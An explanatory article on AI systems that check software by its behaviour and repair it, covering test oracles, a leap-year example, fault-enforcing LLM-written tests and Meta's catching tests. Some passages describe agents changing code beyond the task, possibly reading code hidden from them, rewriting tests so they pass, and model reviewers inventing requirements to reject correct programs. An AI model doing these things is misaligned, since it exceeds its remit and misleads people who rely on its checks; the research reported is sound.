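# AI systems that check software by its behaviour and repair defects on their own

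## What it means to check software by its behaviour

Behavioural checking and repair means running a program, comparing what it does with what it should do, and changing the code where the two differ. Engineers have long automated parts of this work. GenProg, a repair tool published in 2009, deleted and replaced program statements until the program passed its tests. With large language models, one system can now write a program and its tests, find and correct a failure, and deploy the fix before anyone reads the code. However, a model that misunderstands the task can write the same misunderstanding into the program, the test and the fix, so that all three agree. The central question about these systems is how much a passing check proves when this can happen.

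### A function with one mistake

The following function, in the programming language Python, is about the smallest program on which the whole process can go right or wrong.

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The function divides a year by 4 and returns True, meaning a leap year, if there is no remainder. In the civil calendar, according to the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years*, years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for century years that are not divisible by 400. So 1600 and 2000 were leap years, but 1700, 1800 and 1900 were not. The function wrongly accepts those three, so it gives 100 leap days in every 400 years instead of 97.

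A defect is a fault in the code that makes the program depart from its intended behaviour on at least one input. Intended behaviour is what the software's owners or users want it to do, whether or not anyone has written it down.

Whether a behaviour is a defect depends on what the software's owner wants. Microsoft's spreadsheet program Excel wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, and Microsoft has decided to keep it that way. According to Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*, an older spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3, made the assumption first, and Microsoft copied it so that users could move worksheets between the two programs. Correcting it today would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by one day, while keeping it only causes wrong weekdays for dates before 1 March 1900. The same answer would be a defect in a calendar function, and nobody could tell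 the two cases apart from the output alone. For this reason, Keles's *Correctness-Oriented Programming with AI* separates code, behaviour and intent, and defines correctness as "behavior matching the intent."

### Reading code and running it

A programmer can look for the leap-year defect by reading the function or by running it. In *On the reliability of programs*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out that a programmer writes a fixed text, but any claim that the program is correct is a claim about the computations that occur when it runs.

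Reading code can reveal errors on inputs that nobody has tried. Someone who knows the calendar sees at once that the function never mentions 100 or 400, and can conclude that it is wrong about 1800, 1900 and 2100 without running it. Reading also turns up code that runs only in rare circumstances. But the reader has to reason correctly about every part of the program that matters, and programs are long. The Python codebases assembled in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) to measure repair systems average 438,000 lines. The program's text also leaves out much of what determines the result. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) lists configuration settings, database contents and device states among the things that can change what a program does.

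Running the program includes all of that and shows what happened, including how long the program took and how much power it used. But the evidence covers only those runs. A tester who tries 2023 and 2024 gets two right answers and learns nothing about whether the program handles 1900 correctly. Neither running the program nor reading its code shows what it was intended to do. Someone who read Excel's date code carefully but did not know about Lotus 1-2-3 would report a defect that Microsoft does not want fixed.

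### Tests, oracles and false alarms

A test runs a program on a chosen input and uses an oracle to decide whether the output is correct. The oracle can be an assertion (a line of test code that states what must hold), a specification, an older version of the program, a person or a model.

Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a partial function that classes some observed behaviours as "acceptable" or "not acceptable" and gives no answer for others. They compare a real oracle, D, with an imaginary one, G, which is always right. D is sound if, for any behaviour *a*, D(*a*) implies G(*a*), meaning that it accepts only correct behaviour. It is complete if G(*a*) implies D(*a*), meaning that it accepts all correct behaviour. An unsound oracle lets defects through, and an incomplete one raises false alarms. Real oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete, and nobody has access to G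 outside trivial cases.

Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, sort test results by asking whether the test failed and whether it should have. Applied to the faulty leap-year function, their definitions give four cases:

| What the test expects | Result | Should it fail? | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 is not a leap year | fails | yes | true positive |
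| 2023 is not a leap year | passes | no | true negative |
| 2024 is not a leap year | fails | no | false positive |
| 1900 is a leap year | passes | yes | false negative |

A false positive is an alarm about behaviour that was intended. Each one takes up an engineer's time, and Harman and colleagues warn that too many can lead a company to abandon an automated testing tool. They propose that at least 80% of alarms should be right, guessing that engineers will tolerate one false alarm in five.

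Nobody spends time on the false negative in the last row, which makes it dangerous when a model writes the tests. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reports that generating inputs that run is increasingly practical, but writing assertions that capture the intended behaviour rather than the program's current behaviour remains hard. A test that expects the faulty behaviour passes on the faulty code. People who evaluate a test generator only by whether its tests pass and how much of the changed code they run will reward it for such tests.

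Crashing or running out of memory is wrong in nearly any program. Researchers call this common knowledge the implicit oracle. A tool can apply it to almost any software because it requires no specification or knowledge of the program's purpose. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat a crash as a genuine failure regardless of the specification. This rule usually works, but Barr and colleagues point out that a crash can be acceptable or even desired, for instance in a system designed to find crashes. The leap-year function stops with an error when given the word "abc" instead of a year, and its owner may find that acceptable.

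Given 1900, it returns True without an error, so the implicit oracle does not detect the mistake. Catching it requires what Becker and colleagues call the general oracle, the idea of correct behaviour for this particular program. That idea is usually vague and informal, and people often never state it. Barr and colleagues remark that practitioners do not often write specifications. Harman and colleagues reject the assumption that every system has a single true oracle, because engineers and users may differ in what they expect. They suggest that in practice the engineer who makes a code change can decide which behaviour is correct. Becker's team at Meta did roughly this. When a generated test failed on a proposed change, they sent the engineer a short chat message asking whether the new behaviour was intended.

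### One run of the loop

In current systems, an agent usually does most of the checking and repair. An agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it stops. A full run on the leap-year function might go as follows.

1. *Obtain an expectation.* The agent finds the calendar rule in the program's documentation and derives four answers from it: 1900 no, 2000 yes, 2023 no, 2024 yes.
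2. *Run.* It calls the function on those four years.
3. *Compare.* The function returns True, True, False and True. The answer for 1900 does not match.
4. *Locate.* Here the fault can only be in one line. In a large program the faulty line may lie many steps away from the wrong output, and finding it can be most of the work.
5. *Patch.* A patch is a change to code meant to remove a defect. Suppose the agent writes `year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0`, which excludes every century year.
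6. *Recheck.* The agent runs all four tests again. The answer for 1900 is now right, but the answer for 2000 has become wrong. This is a regression: behaviour that was correct before a change and is wrong after it. The agent goes back to the code and writes `year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`, and all four tests pass.
7. *Release.* The corrected function replaces the old one in the running software.

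The outcome depended most on the first step. If the agent had left 2000 out of its list, the first patch would have passed. That patch is wrong for one year in every 400, compared with three for the original, but the one year is 2000, which probably appears in far more people's records than 1900 does. If the agent had taken its expected answers from the function's existing output, it would have found no mismatch and changed nothing.

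### Three degrees of autonomy

Repair systems have three degrees of autonomy, depending on how a person is involved in releasing a fix. A system may propose a fix that an engineer can use, rewrite or ignore. It may apply the fix itself after someone approves it. Or it may apply the fix unattended, so the corrected leap-year function could be in use before anyone knows that the old one was wrong. Even when approval is required, a person can approve a patch without reading the code, having seen only that its tests pass.

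Harman and colleagues face the same choice with machine-written tests. These are less risky than machine-written fixes because adding a test doesn't change the program itself, but they still advise against adding such tests to a codebase automatically. An engineer may need only seconds to judge whether an assertion is reasonable, and by their analysis this check removes three of the five ways a generated test can mislead. They make an exception only for disposable tests, which engineers use to check a single change and then throw away.

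### Why passing tests cannot settle the matter

A leap-year function can pass tests for 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024 and still be wrong about other years. For example, `year % 4 == 0 and year != 1900` gives the right answer for all four but is wrong about 1800 and 2100. Adding those two years to the tests would expose the error, but a version with exceptions for 1800, 1900 and 2100 would pass the new tests and still be wrong about 2200. For any finite list of tests on a function with unlimited inputs, some incorrect program passes them all.

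Even a large number of tests can miss a rare defect. The original function is wrong for 3 years in every 400, so a test of *n* randomly chosen years misses the defect with probability (397/400)ⁿ, or about 47% for a hundred years. Testing only familiar years is worse, because the function is right for every year from 1901 to 2099 and a tester who stays within that range will never see it fail.

Dijkstra concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence," and used a multiplication circuit to explain why. His university had a computer that worked on 27-bit numbers, which allows 2⁵⁴ different multiplications. At 2¹⁴ a second, trying each of them once would take 2⁴⁰ seconds, or roughly 30,000 years. Faster hardware does not make this method practical, because the numbers have grown too. A machine that performs a billion multiplications a second could test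 Dijkstra's circuit in about seven months, but it would need about 10²² years to try all 2¹²⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers.

Hillel Wayne, who writes about software correctness, discusses a limit to this saying in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. When there are few enough possible inputs, a tester can try them all, and if every test passes, the program is proven correct for those inputs. The leap-year function can be tested this way if it only needs to handle the years 1583 to 9999, because a computer can make those 8,417 calls in a moment. The tester still needs to know the right answer for each year. If they believe that every fourth year is a leap year, the faulty function will pass all 8,417 tests.

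Reading the code can further reduce the number of tests needed. The corrected function uses only the year's remainders after division by 4, 100 and 400. These repeat every 400 years, so if the function is correct for any 400 consecutive years, it is correct for all years. *On the reliability of programs* recommends using knowledge of a program's internal structure in this way, to show that if certain cases work, the rest must work too. Formal proof extends this reasoning until no test cases are needed. Anyone who treats the program as a black box can't reason this way, because without seeing the code they can't rule out a special exception for, say, the year 3172.

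Researchers score repair systems with finite sets of tests, most prominently on SWE-bench, a benchmark that Jimenez and colleagues built from 2,294 bug reports and feature requests in 12 Python projects on GitHub. For each task, the system receives only the report and the code as it stood, and writes a patch. Its score is the share of tasks for which the patch passes a set of hidden tests. Some of these tests fail until the problem is solved, and others check that earlier behaviour still works.

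Those tests are oracles too, and they sometimes accept faulty repairs or reject correct ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks from a 500-task version that engineers had already screened for quality. The audit found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One test required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so working repairs that used another name failed. OpenAI had picked tasks that one of its models often failed, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower, but the flawed tasks in the audit alone make up about a sixth of the 500. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory, and it stopped reporting scores on that version.

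## Where the system gets its idea of correct behaviour

In the leap-year example, the agent took its expected answers from the program's documentation. It could also have taken them from the code, an older release, another calendar program, a person, or what the model learned in training. The resulting tests might look identical but would catch different defects.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) calls this origin the source of authority, meaning whatever someone would point to when defending a pass or a fail. It reviews 83 peer-reviewed studies in which a language model wrote an oracle or acted as one, and sorts them into seven categories. The table applies those categories to the faulty function's answer for 1900.

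| Source of authority | Studies relying mainly on it | Verdict on "1900 is a leap year" |
|---|---|---|
| Written description of intended behaviour | 35 | Wrong, if the description covers century years |
| The existing code | 17 | Right |
| The model's own knowledge | 17 | Wrong, if the model recalls the full rule |
| A person's answers or criteria | 7 | Wrong, if the person knows the rule |
| A separate implementation | 5 | Wrong, unless it contains the same mistake |
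| An earlier version | 2 | Right, if it contained the same mistake |
| Crashes and malformed output | 0 | No objection |

These are counts of research projects and don't show how often companies use each source. In 42 of the 83 studies, the oracle needed no written specification. Models usually receive the code even when they have another source of information. Among 20 oracle generators surveyed in *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), 75% gave the model the program under test, 30% a specification and 20% documentation.

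### What each source can detect

Written requirements can expose a defect that has been in the program since its first release, provided that nobody derived them from the program. Most of the 35 studies in this group used requirements written in ordinary language, such as comments and interface documentation. A test based on a requirement inherits the requirement's errors and omissions. For example, "The function must recognise leap years" omits the rule for identifying them, so whoever writes the test has to find it elsewhere.

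An oracle taken from the existing code accepts whatever the code does now. It helps an engineer rewrite the leap-year function for speed without changing any answers, but it cannot reveal a defect that is already there. Mughal and Bilal put existing tests in the same category, because the systems they reviewed treat those tests as a record of current behaviour, including any mistakes.

Comparing a program with its earlier version reveals regressions without anyone writing down the right answers. However, it misses faults that both versions share, and it flags deliberate changes along with accidental ones. If an engineer corrects the leap-year function, the comparison reports a changed answer for 1900. Determining whether the new answer was intended requires another method. At Meta, a model infers this from the code change.

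A separate implementation can expose any fault it doesn't share with the program under test, so its value depends on how independent the two are. Excel wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, a mistake that came from Lotus 1-2-3, where according to Microsoft it made leap years easier to handle. Microsoft's Multiplan shared the mistake, so a tester who compared the three programs would have found that they all accepted February 29, 1900, a date that never existed. In a recent variant, a model writes several implementations and takes their consensus as the expected answer. Mughal and Bilal consider this the least independent kind of reference.

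Testers can also check outputs against a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the outputs for different inputs should relate to each other. They can do this without knowing the right answer for any single input. For example, the leap-year function should give the same answer for any year and the year 400 years later. The faulty function passes this check because 400 is divisible by 4. A stronger check is that any 400 consecutive years must contain 97 leap years. The faulty function gives 100 and fails, although the check doesn't identify the three wrong years.

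Mughal and Bilal classify relations as a form of oracle rather than a source, because someone or something still has to supply the number 97. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Test Generation* that relations can hold for only some inputs. The 400-year rule would raise a false alarm in a program for historians, because 1500 was a leap year in the Julian calendar then in use, but 1900 was not a leap year in the Gregorian calendar.

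People can judge behaviour that nobody has written down, and the software's owner can say what the software is for. But they can only judge the cases they see, and they can be mistaken or disagree with each other.

A system can use a model's own knowledge when it has no documents and nobody to ask. Seven of the 17 studies that relied on this knowledge dealt with mobile apps, graphical interfaces or self-driving cars, where testers rarely have a specification that a computer can run. The knowledge covers public facts and common conventions, but not a particular owner's decisions. Mughal and Bilal warn that an oracle with no other support "can be wrong with no signal that it is."

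### Writing the check or judging the result

In 65 of the 83 studies, the model wrote a check, usually an assertion, and ordinary software ran it. In 16, the model itself judged the output, and in the other two it validated oracles that came from elsewhere. An engineer can read an assertion before using it, and it always returns the same result for the same output. A model that judges outputs directly can handle results that are hard to capture in an assertion, including whole user tasks, but someone has to trust a new judgement on each run.

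Whether a model writes or judges, its verdict may rest on a specification or on memory, and a model given a specification may not follow it. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, asked models whether programs met their written task descriptions, and the models often rejected correct programs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) classifies the reasons that models give for such rejections. Models sometimes invent requirements, reject a program for being slow when speed was not required, or report an error at a boundary that the program handles correctly.

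Oracles can also be too lenient. Of the reviewed studies, 38 mention weak or missing assertions, compared with 11 that mention assertions so strict that they reject correct behaviour. The true balance is uncertain because few researchers measure it directly. Only 13 studies planted faults to see whether the oracle caught them, while 52 compared the oracle with a known good one.

### How a test records a fault as correct

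Suppose a model reads the faulty leap-year function and writes tests for it. One of them might be:

```python
assert is_leap(1900) == True
```

This test passes and runs every line of the function. If someone later corrects the function, the test will fail, and an engineer will have to work out whether the test or the correction is wrong. An agent told to keep all tests passing could put the defect back.

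Older test generators such as EvoSuite treat the current code as correct by design, so their tests describe the program's actual behaviour instead of its intended behaviour. Language models might do better, since they can use names and comments as clues to what the programmer intended.

In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) showed four models code from 24 Java projects, along with a test and an assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct. All four accepted correct assertions less often when the researchers had planted a fault in the code. Given the whole class (the surrounding unit of code) and its documentation, DeepSeek V3 accepted 55% of correct assertions when the code was correct and 39% when it was faulty. For Codestral, a model specialised for programming, the figures were 81% and 72%. When the researchers replaced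 descriptive test and variable names with labels such as "test0" and "var0", GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points. These models are now old, and most of them performed poorly even on assertions about correct code.

A later experiment used newer models and faults that models had made. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had models write ten programs for each task in three sets of Python exercises. They kept programs that ran but gave wrong answers, discarded those that failed more than half of the reference tests, and chose the hardest remaining fault for each task. Five models then wrote tests. A fault counted as detected only if a model produced a discriminating test, one that fails on the defective code and passes on correctly repaired code.

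Models that saw only the task description detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% when they wrote the tests after the faulty code. The second setup imitated an ordinary coding session, in which a user asks for a program and then for tests in the same conversation. In a related comparison, models given both the description and the code did hardly better than models given only the code. They seemed to rely mostly on the code when they could see it.

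Asking the models for more reasoning did not solve the problem. When they summarised the code first, reasoned step by step, or checked their own tests, their fault detection rate was 13 to 16 percentage points lower than when they worked from the description alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it checked its own work and 4,374 from the description, but the smaller set found more faults. The number of lines the tests ran did not explain the gap either. In many cases, tests from the description triggered the faulty behaviour less often but detected more faults, which suggests their expected answers were better.

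The same problem occurs in real projects. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives the example of a text-comparison function in a widely used Java library. A model that was given the version with a known historical bug treated the faulty behaviour as intended and wrote a test that required it.

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* measures how often this happens and how long such tests last. The researchers planted small faults in code from 145 past changes to three large Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests while seeing only the faulty version. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of its tests were "fault-enforcing", meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code.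 Only 2.4% to 4.8% were "discriminating" tests, which did the reverse, and the rest did not distinguish the two versions. In one SciPy case, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, and the generated test passed only if an ordinary call produced an error.

The researchers followed each fault-enforcing test through the project's later changes. Between 83% and 91% of these tests still accepted their fault at the end. The developers' own tests would have caught the fault at some point in 36% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6% of the Qiskit and 8% of the pandas cases.

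Part of the cause is that test generators normally keep a test only if it passes on the current code, so they rewrite or discard any test that exposes a fault. The study found discriminating tests only because it also kept tests that still failed after six attempts. Planted faults are simpler than many real ones, and a stronger model than Haiku 4.5 might recognise more of them. But a tool that discards every failing test cannot report a defect, however good its model is. Liang and colleagues describe the same danger in automatic test repair, where replacing a test's expected value with the program's actual output can erase the violation the test had found.

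### Hiding the code from the test writer

The simplest remedy is to write the tests from the description, in a fresh conversation where the model cannot see the program. This raised detection to 25% in the 2026 experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues. On one set of exercises, tests written from deliberately vague descriptions alone still found 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests written from the full description plus the code.

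Even so, three quarters of the faults went undetected. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) helps to explain why. The models in that study had inputs known to trigger the faults and explicit descriptions of the intended behaviour, but their tests still caught at most about 30% of the faults. Since the inputs were right, the weakness lay in the expected answers. Both studies selected faults that were hard to find, so detection rates for ordinary defects may be higher.

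Models can do much better when a requirement addresses exactly the behaviour that went wrong. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) took ten real bugs from a Java library and wrote a plain-language requirement for each. Five models had to write code to work out the expected results without seeing the program or any example answers. The researchers compared these results with their own reading of the requirement and with the program's actual behaviour.

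The models' average agreement with the requirement ranged from 66% for Mistral-7B to 89% for DeepSeek-V3. Agreement with the program was slightly lower for four of the five models, which is consistent with their following the requirement. Every model handled a time-zone bug perfectly, but all did poorly on a rule for choosing a number format by counting decimal digits.

These results are probably better than a team could expect in practice. Ma and Eisty describe their study as a pilot, and they wrote the requirements after looking at how developers had fixed the bugs, so each requirement covered the case that someone had got wrong. The original requirements may have left that case out, which could be how the bug arose.

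Hiding the code also has a drawback, because a test writer needs to know what the program's parts are called and how to use them. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2025) found that more code led to better results. The researchers asked two older models to fill in the missing assertions in tests for 36 real Java bugs. The models produced a discriminating test in 41% of attempts when given only the rest of the test, and in 54% when given the whole faulty class.

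Much of this difference came from whether the tests compiled, or could be turned into a runnable program, so the result is weaker evidence against hiding the code than it seems. Only 49% compiled without the class, compared with 76% with it. Among those that compiled, about 83% were discriminating without the class and 70% with it. The easier cases may have been more likely to compile, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits a compromise in which the test writer sees names, types and documentation but not the code that implements them.

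An agent that can search files and run commands may find code that its user meant to hide. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) replaced the relevant code with placeholders that stop with an error. It still had to check the agents' activity logs for access to files that could reveal the answers, and it reran the affected attempts under tighter restrictions.

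The description may itself come from the code. Liang and colleagues point out that if a model writes documentation for a faulty function, tests based on that documentation are still based on the faulty function. For example, a model documenting the leap-year function might write "returns True if the year is divisible by 4." A second model working from that documentation would then write the same wrong test for 1900, even if it never saw the code.

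### Asking the user

When a requirement is ambiguous, the system can ask for clarification, but it is hard to tell which questions are worth someone's time. Models often miss necessary questions when they decide for themselves whether to ask. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, generates several programs and asks a question when they behave differently. This produces many unnecessary questions, since the programs may differ only because one contains an error.

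*CONTRA* (2026) presents a method for deciding which questions an agent needs to ask. It generates programs for each possible answer to a question, runs them, and checks whether the answer changes what the program does. For the leap-year function, "Should years before 1582 follow the old calendar?" would be worth asking because the answer changes the result for 1500. A question about how to arrange the arithmetic would be unnecessary. With four different coding agents, the method scored higher than its competitors at asking necessary questions and avoiding others.

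*SWE-Clar* (2026) describes a test of whether an agent can find out what a client wants and then build it. The agent receives incomplete requirements for a new program and questions a simulated client, played by another model that has the complete requirements. It then has to build the software without further help. Researchers score the software with acceptance tests and use separate questions about the requirements to score what the agent learned, so they can tell whether it failed at questioning the client or at building the software. Real clients are harder to question because they may not have decided what they want.

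### Inferring intent from reports and documentation

Often nobody is available to say what the software should do, so the system has to infer it from whatever people have written. An early example is *SpecRover* (Ruan, Zhang and Roychoudhury, 2024), a repair agent built to fix problems reported on GitHub. A bug report usually describes how the whole program misbehaves, but a repair has to change particular functions. As SpecRover searched the code, it wrote a short description of how each relevant function should behave once the problem was fixed.

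In one case, a user reported that the machine-learning library scikit-learn crashed when given text labels. SpecRover traced the crash to a function that checks input data, and inferred that the function should accept text without trying to convert it into numbers. Its first patch fixed only one of two faulty conversions. A second model, acting as reviewer, compared the patch with the user's report and a test result and rejected it, and the next patch was correct.

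SpecRover solved 19.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench, the best result among open-source agents at the time. But its inferences were not reliable enough to certify a repair. On a smaller set of tasks, the reviewer approved 52 patches along with their tests, but only 26 of those patches were correct. It also rejected 16 correct patches. Some of the generated tests were wrong. One compared an object with a piece of text, so every patch would have failed it. The reviewer detected this error and approved the correct patch, which a system relying on the test alone would have rejected.

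### When the requirements are wrong or silent

These remedies help a system recover what people wrote or meant, but they don't help if the written requirement is wrong and nobody questions it. Suppose the documentation for the leap-year function gives the rule as "every fourth year." A careful test writer who never sees the code will expect 1900 to be a leap year, the faulty function will return the same answer, and no comparison between documentation, test and program will reveal a problem. A model might detect the error because the calendar rule is public knowledge, but it would have no such advantage with a company's refund policy.

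Requirements also leave things out. Liang and colleagues give the example of a function that must return a sorted copy of a list and leave the original unchanged. A test that checks only the order of the result will accept a function that also rearranges the original. A test that expects equal items in a particular order, which the requirement doesn't specify, may reject a correct function. When a requirement doesn't cover a case, an oracle may miss a defect by giving no verdict or raise a false alarm by guessing.

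Comparing sources can at least reveal such gaps, if neither is based on the other. For example, if the documentation defines every fourth year as a leap year but the model has learned that 1900 was not one, the system can report the conflict. The owner can then correct both the documentation and the function, or keep the mistake for compatibility, as Microsoft did.

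## Generating tests for each code change

When an engineer submits a change to a program, a system can test it before it reaches users by using the old version of the code and a description of the change's purpose to judge what correct behaviour is. Many changes arrive without tests of their own. *ADAPT* (2026) cites an analysis of 160 popular GitHub projects in which, on average, 63% of accepted changes to production code (the code that users run) did not touch any test file. Becker's team at Meta has generated tests for individual changes since September 2025.

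### Tests that are meant to fail

Most test generators produce what Harman and colleagues call hardening tests, which pass on the current code and guard against future mistakes but cannot reveal a defect in the change being tested. For example, a test that expects 2000 to be a leap year passes on a correct function and will fail if someone later breaks the rule for 2000.

A catching test is a test that a system generates for one code change and that should fail if the change is faulty. Nobody can add it to the codebase with the change it fails on, so either the engineer corrects the code or someone throws the test away.

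Meta's system looks for regressions, so it keeps tests that pass on the old version and fail on the new one. *ADAPT* looks for tests that fail on the old version and pass on the new one. Such tests are good for recording what a change added, but using them assumes that the change is correct.

Becker and colleagues call any failure on the new version a weak catch. It is a strong catch if the test ought to fail, meaning that the change really is faulty. In the notation of Harman and colleagues, a test *t* is a strong catch of a regression in a new version R if

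Passes(*t*, old version) and Fails(*t*, R) and Oracle(*t*, R) = fail.

A computer can check the first two conditions by running the test twice. The third is the oracle problem again. Suppose one engineer breaks a correct leap-year function so that it returns False for 2000, and another corrects a faulty function so that it returns False for 1900. In both cases, a test based on the old behaviour fails because True has become False. The first failure is a strong catch and the second is a false positive.

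Like any comparison with an earlier version, this method misses defects that both versions share. It also misses defects in new features.

### Planting faults on purpose

Meta's method builds on mutation testing, which measures how well a set of tests detects faults. A tool makes copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small fault. A test "kills" a mutant if it passes on the original and fails on the mutant. Tests that kill few mutants would probably miss many real faults too, even if they run every line of the program.

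Some mutants cannot be killed because they behave exactly like the original. In the correct leap-year function, replacing `year % 400 == 0` with `year % 16 == 0` does not change any result, since a century year is divisible by 16 exactly when it is divisible by 400. No program can recognise all such equivalent mutants. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* deals with them by asking a model to write a test that kills each mutant, and discarding the mutant if several attempts fail.

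Mutation testing long required too many resources for large codebases. According to Meta's *LLMs Are the Key to Mutation Testing and Better Compliance* (2025), language models removed the barriers to using it at scale. Mutation testing can also be used to grade the tests that coding agents write. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) planted 1,962 small faults in code that agents had patched. The agents' tests caught 73% of the faults in code that the task required, but only 31% of those in code that the agents had changed needlessly, where a regression would be most surprising. Of the needless changes that the researchers probed, 89% altered the program's behaviour, for instance by raising a new error.

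### How Meta's system tests a change

Testing every change this way would cost too much, so Meta uses a model trained on past changes to pick the riskiest. The system tests the previous day's selection overnight on spare computers. Harman and colleagues estimate that a proposed change typically waits about eight hours for its first human review, so this is fast enough to be useful.

The more elaborate of Meta's two methods is "intent-aware". Suppose that the leap-year function is correct and an engineer submits this replacement under the title "Simplify is_leap":

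```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0
```

1. *Infer the purpose.* A model reads the change, its title and its summary, and concludes that the function should give the same answers with simpler code.
2. *List the risks.* The model describes how an attempt at this could go wrong. The new code might lose the exception for century years, or the exception to that exception for years divisible by 400.
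3. *Build mutants.* For each risk, the model plants a matching fault in the old version. One mutant accepts every fourth year, and the other rejects every century year.
4. *Generate tests.* The model writes tests that pass on the old version and fail on a mutant. A test that expects False for 1900 kills the first mutant, and a test that expects True for 2000 kills the second.
5. *Run them on the real change.* The test for 1900 passes. The test for 2000 fails, so it is a weak catch.
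6. *Assess the failure.* Automated assessors estimate whether the new behaviour was intended. If the failure looks serious, a person asks the engineer whether `is_leap(2000)` should now return False.

Here one mutant behaves exactly like the faulty change, but the method does not require this. It relies on the coupling hypothesis, a long-studied idea in mutation testing that tests able to detect simple planted faults also detect many real ones.

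The simpler method, which Becker's team calls "dodgy diff" ("diff" is Meta's word for a proposed change), skips the first three steps. It treats the change as the mutant and generates tests that distinguish it from the old version. When a change is supposed to alter behaviour, such tests are easy to write but usually raise false alarms.

### What the two methods caught

Becker and colleagues compared both methods with generators that write tests without seeing the change. For ten days in November 2025, they ran these generators on the same changes as the two methods. They also counted weak catches among failing tests left over from an existing tool, collected over a longer period.

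| Method | Tests | Weak catches | Changes with a weak catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover failing tests | 13,001 | 29 (0.2%) | not reported |
| Tests of the old version, no further requirement | 4,499 | 89 (2.0%) | 43 of 1,185 (3.6%) |
| Tests of the old version that run untested lines | 1,440 | 14 (0.9%) | not reported |
| Tests of the old version that kill mutants | 754 | 6 (0.8%) | 5 of 322 (1.6%) |
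| Change treated as the fault | 1,621 | 41 (2.5%) | 26 of 654 (4.0%) |
| Intent-aware | 811 | 52 (6.4%) | 49 of 617 (7.9%) |

More than half of the 22,126 tests came from the existing tool. The percentages in the last column cover only high-risk changes for which the method generated tests.

Using the purpose of a change to generate tests clearly made each test more productive. The intent-aware method produced a weak catch on 49 changes. The simplest generator, which had no information about the change, produced one on 43 but needed more than five times as many tests. The method that treats the change as the fault was only slightly more productive per test than the simplest generator.

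All these figures count weak catches. InfoQ's *Meta Reports 4x Higher Bug Detection with Just-in-Time Testing* (2026) reported a fourfold increase in weak catches compared with hardening tests as a fourfold improvement in bug detection, which the experiment did not measure.

The evidence on real defects comes from a small trial between mid-September and the end of October 2025, in which Becker's team messaged 41 engineers, each about a changed behaviour. Eight of the alarms (19.5%) were strong catches, and a detailed analysis found that four of those defects would have caused serious failures. For the other four, engineers added protective code in two cases and abandoned the change in two. Becker's team suggests that 5% to 20% of bugs are normally serious, so half would be a very good result for targeting risky changes, but eight defects are too few to establish a rate.

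Engineers needed at most a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm, because the message described the behaviour and they did not have to read the test. The team preferred alarms that an engineer could judge at a glance, such as an expression that used to be true and is now false. A change in the order of items in a large data structure takes far longer to check, so the team would tolerate fewer false alarms of that kind.

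Meta (2026) later said publicly that catching tests "only require human review when a bug is actually caught." In the trial, 33 of 41 engineers reviewed an alarm that was not a strong catch, and colleagues had screened the alarms before sending them.

Most of the tests that the system generates pass on the change (7,987 of 8,797 in one month), and Becker's team proposes keeping them to guard against future regressions. But a passing test may record a fault as correct, as the previous section described. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* simulated projects that accumulated such tests over many changes. At the end, 83% to 92% of the planted faults still had a test enforcing them. The developers' own tests detected only 14% to 30% of the faults.

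### Sorting real alarms from false ones

Meta uses three assessors, and each scores a weak catch from −1 (almost certainly a false alarm) to 1 (almost certainly a real defect).

The first is a set of rules that engineers wrote after examining 600 weak catches. Some rules flag bad tests, such as those that fail because the testing software broke or because they require a function to call another a fixed number of times. Others flag suspicious code changes, such as any change in behaviour when the engineer only meant to tidy the code or remove unused parts.

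The other two assessors use language models, which receive the test, its failure, the code change and the inferred purpose. One prompts Llama 3.3 to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the failure is unexpected, and converts the probability of that answer into a score. The other prompts several models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, to rate the likelihood of a real defect as high, medium or low, and takes the median rating.

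Discarding the alarms with the lowest model scores cut human reviewers' work by about 70%. More than 98% of the discarded alarms were false, but almost all weak catches are false, so an assessor that rejected everything would have scored nearly as well. Becker's team believes no real defects were lost, but this is harder to verify.

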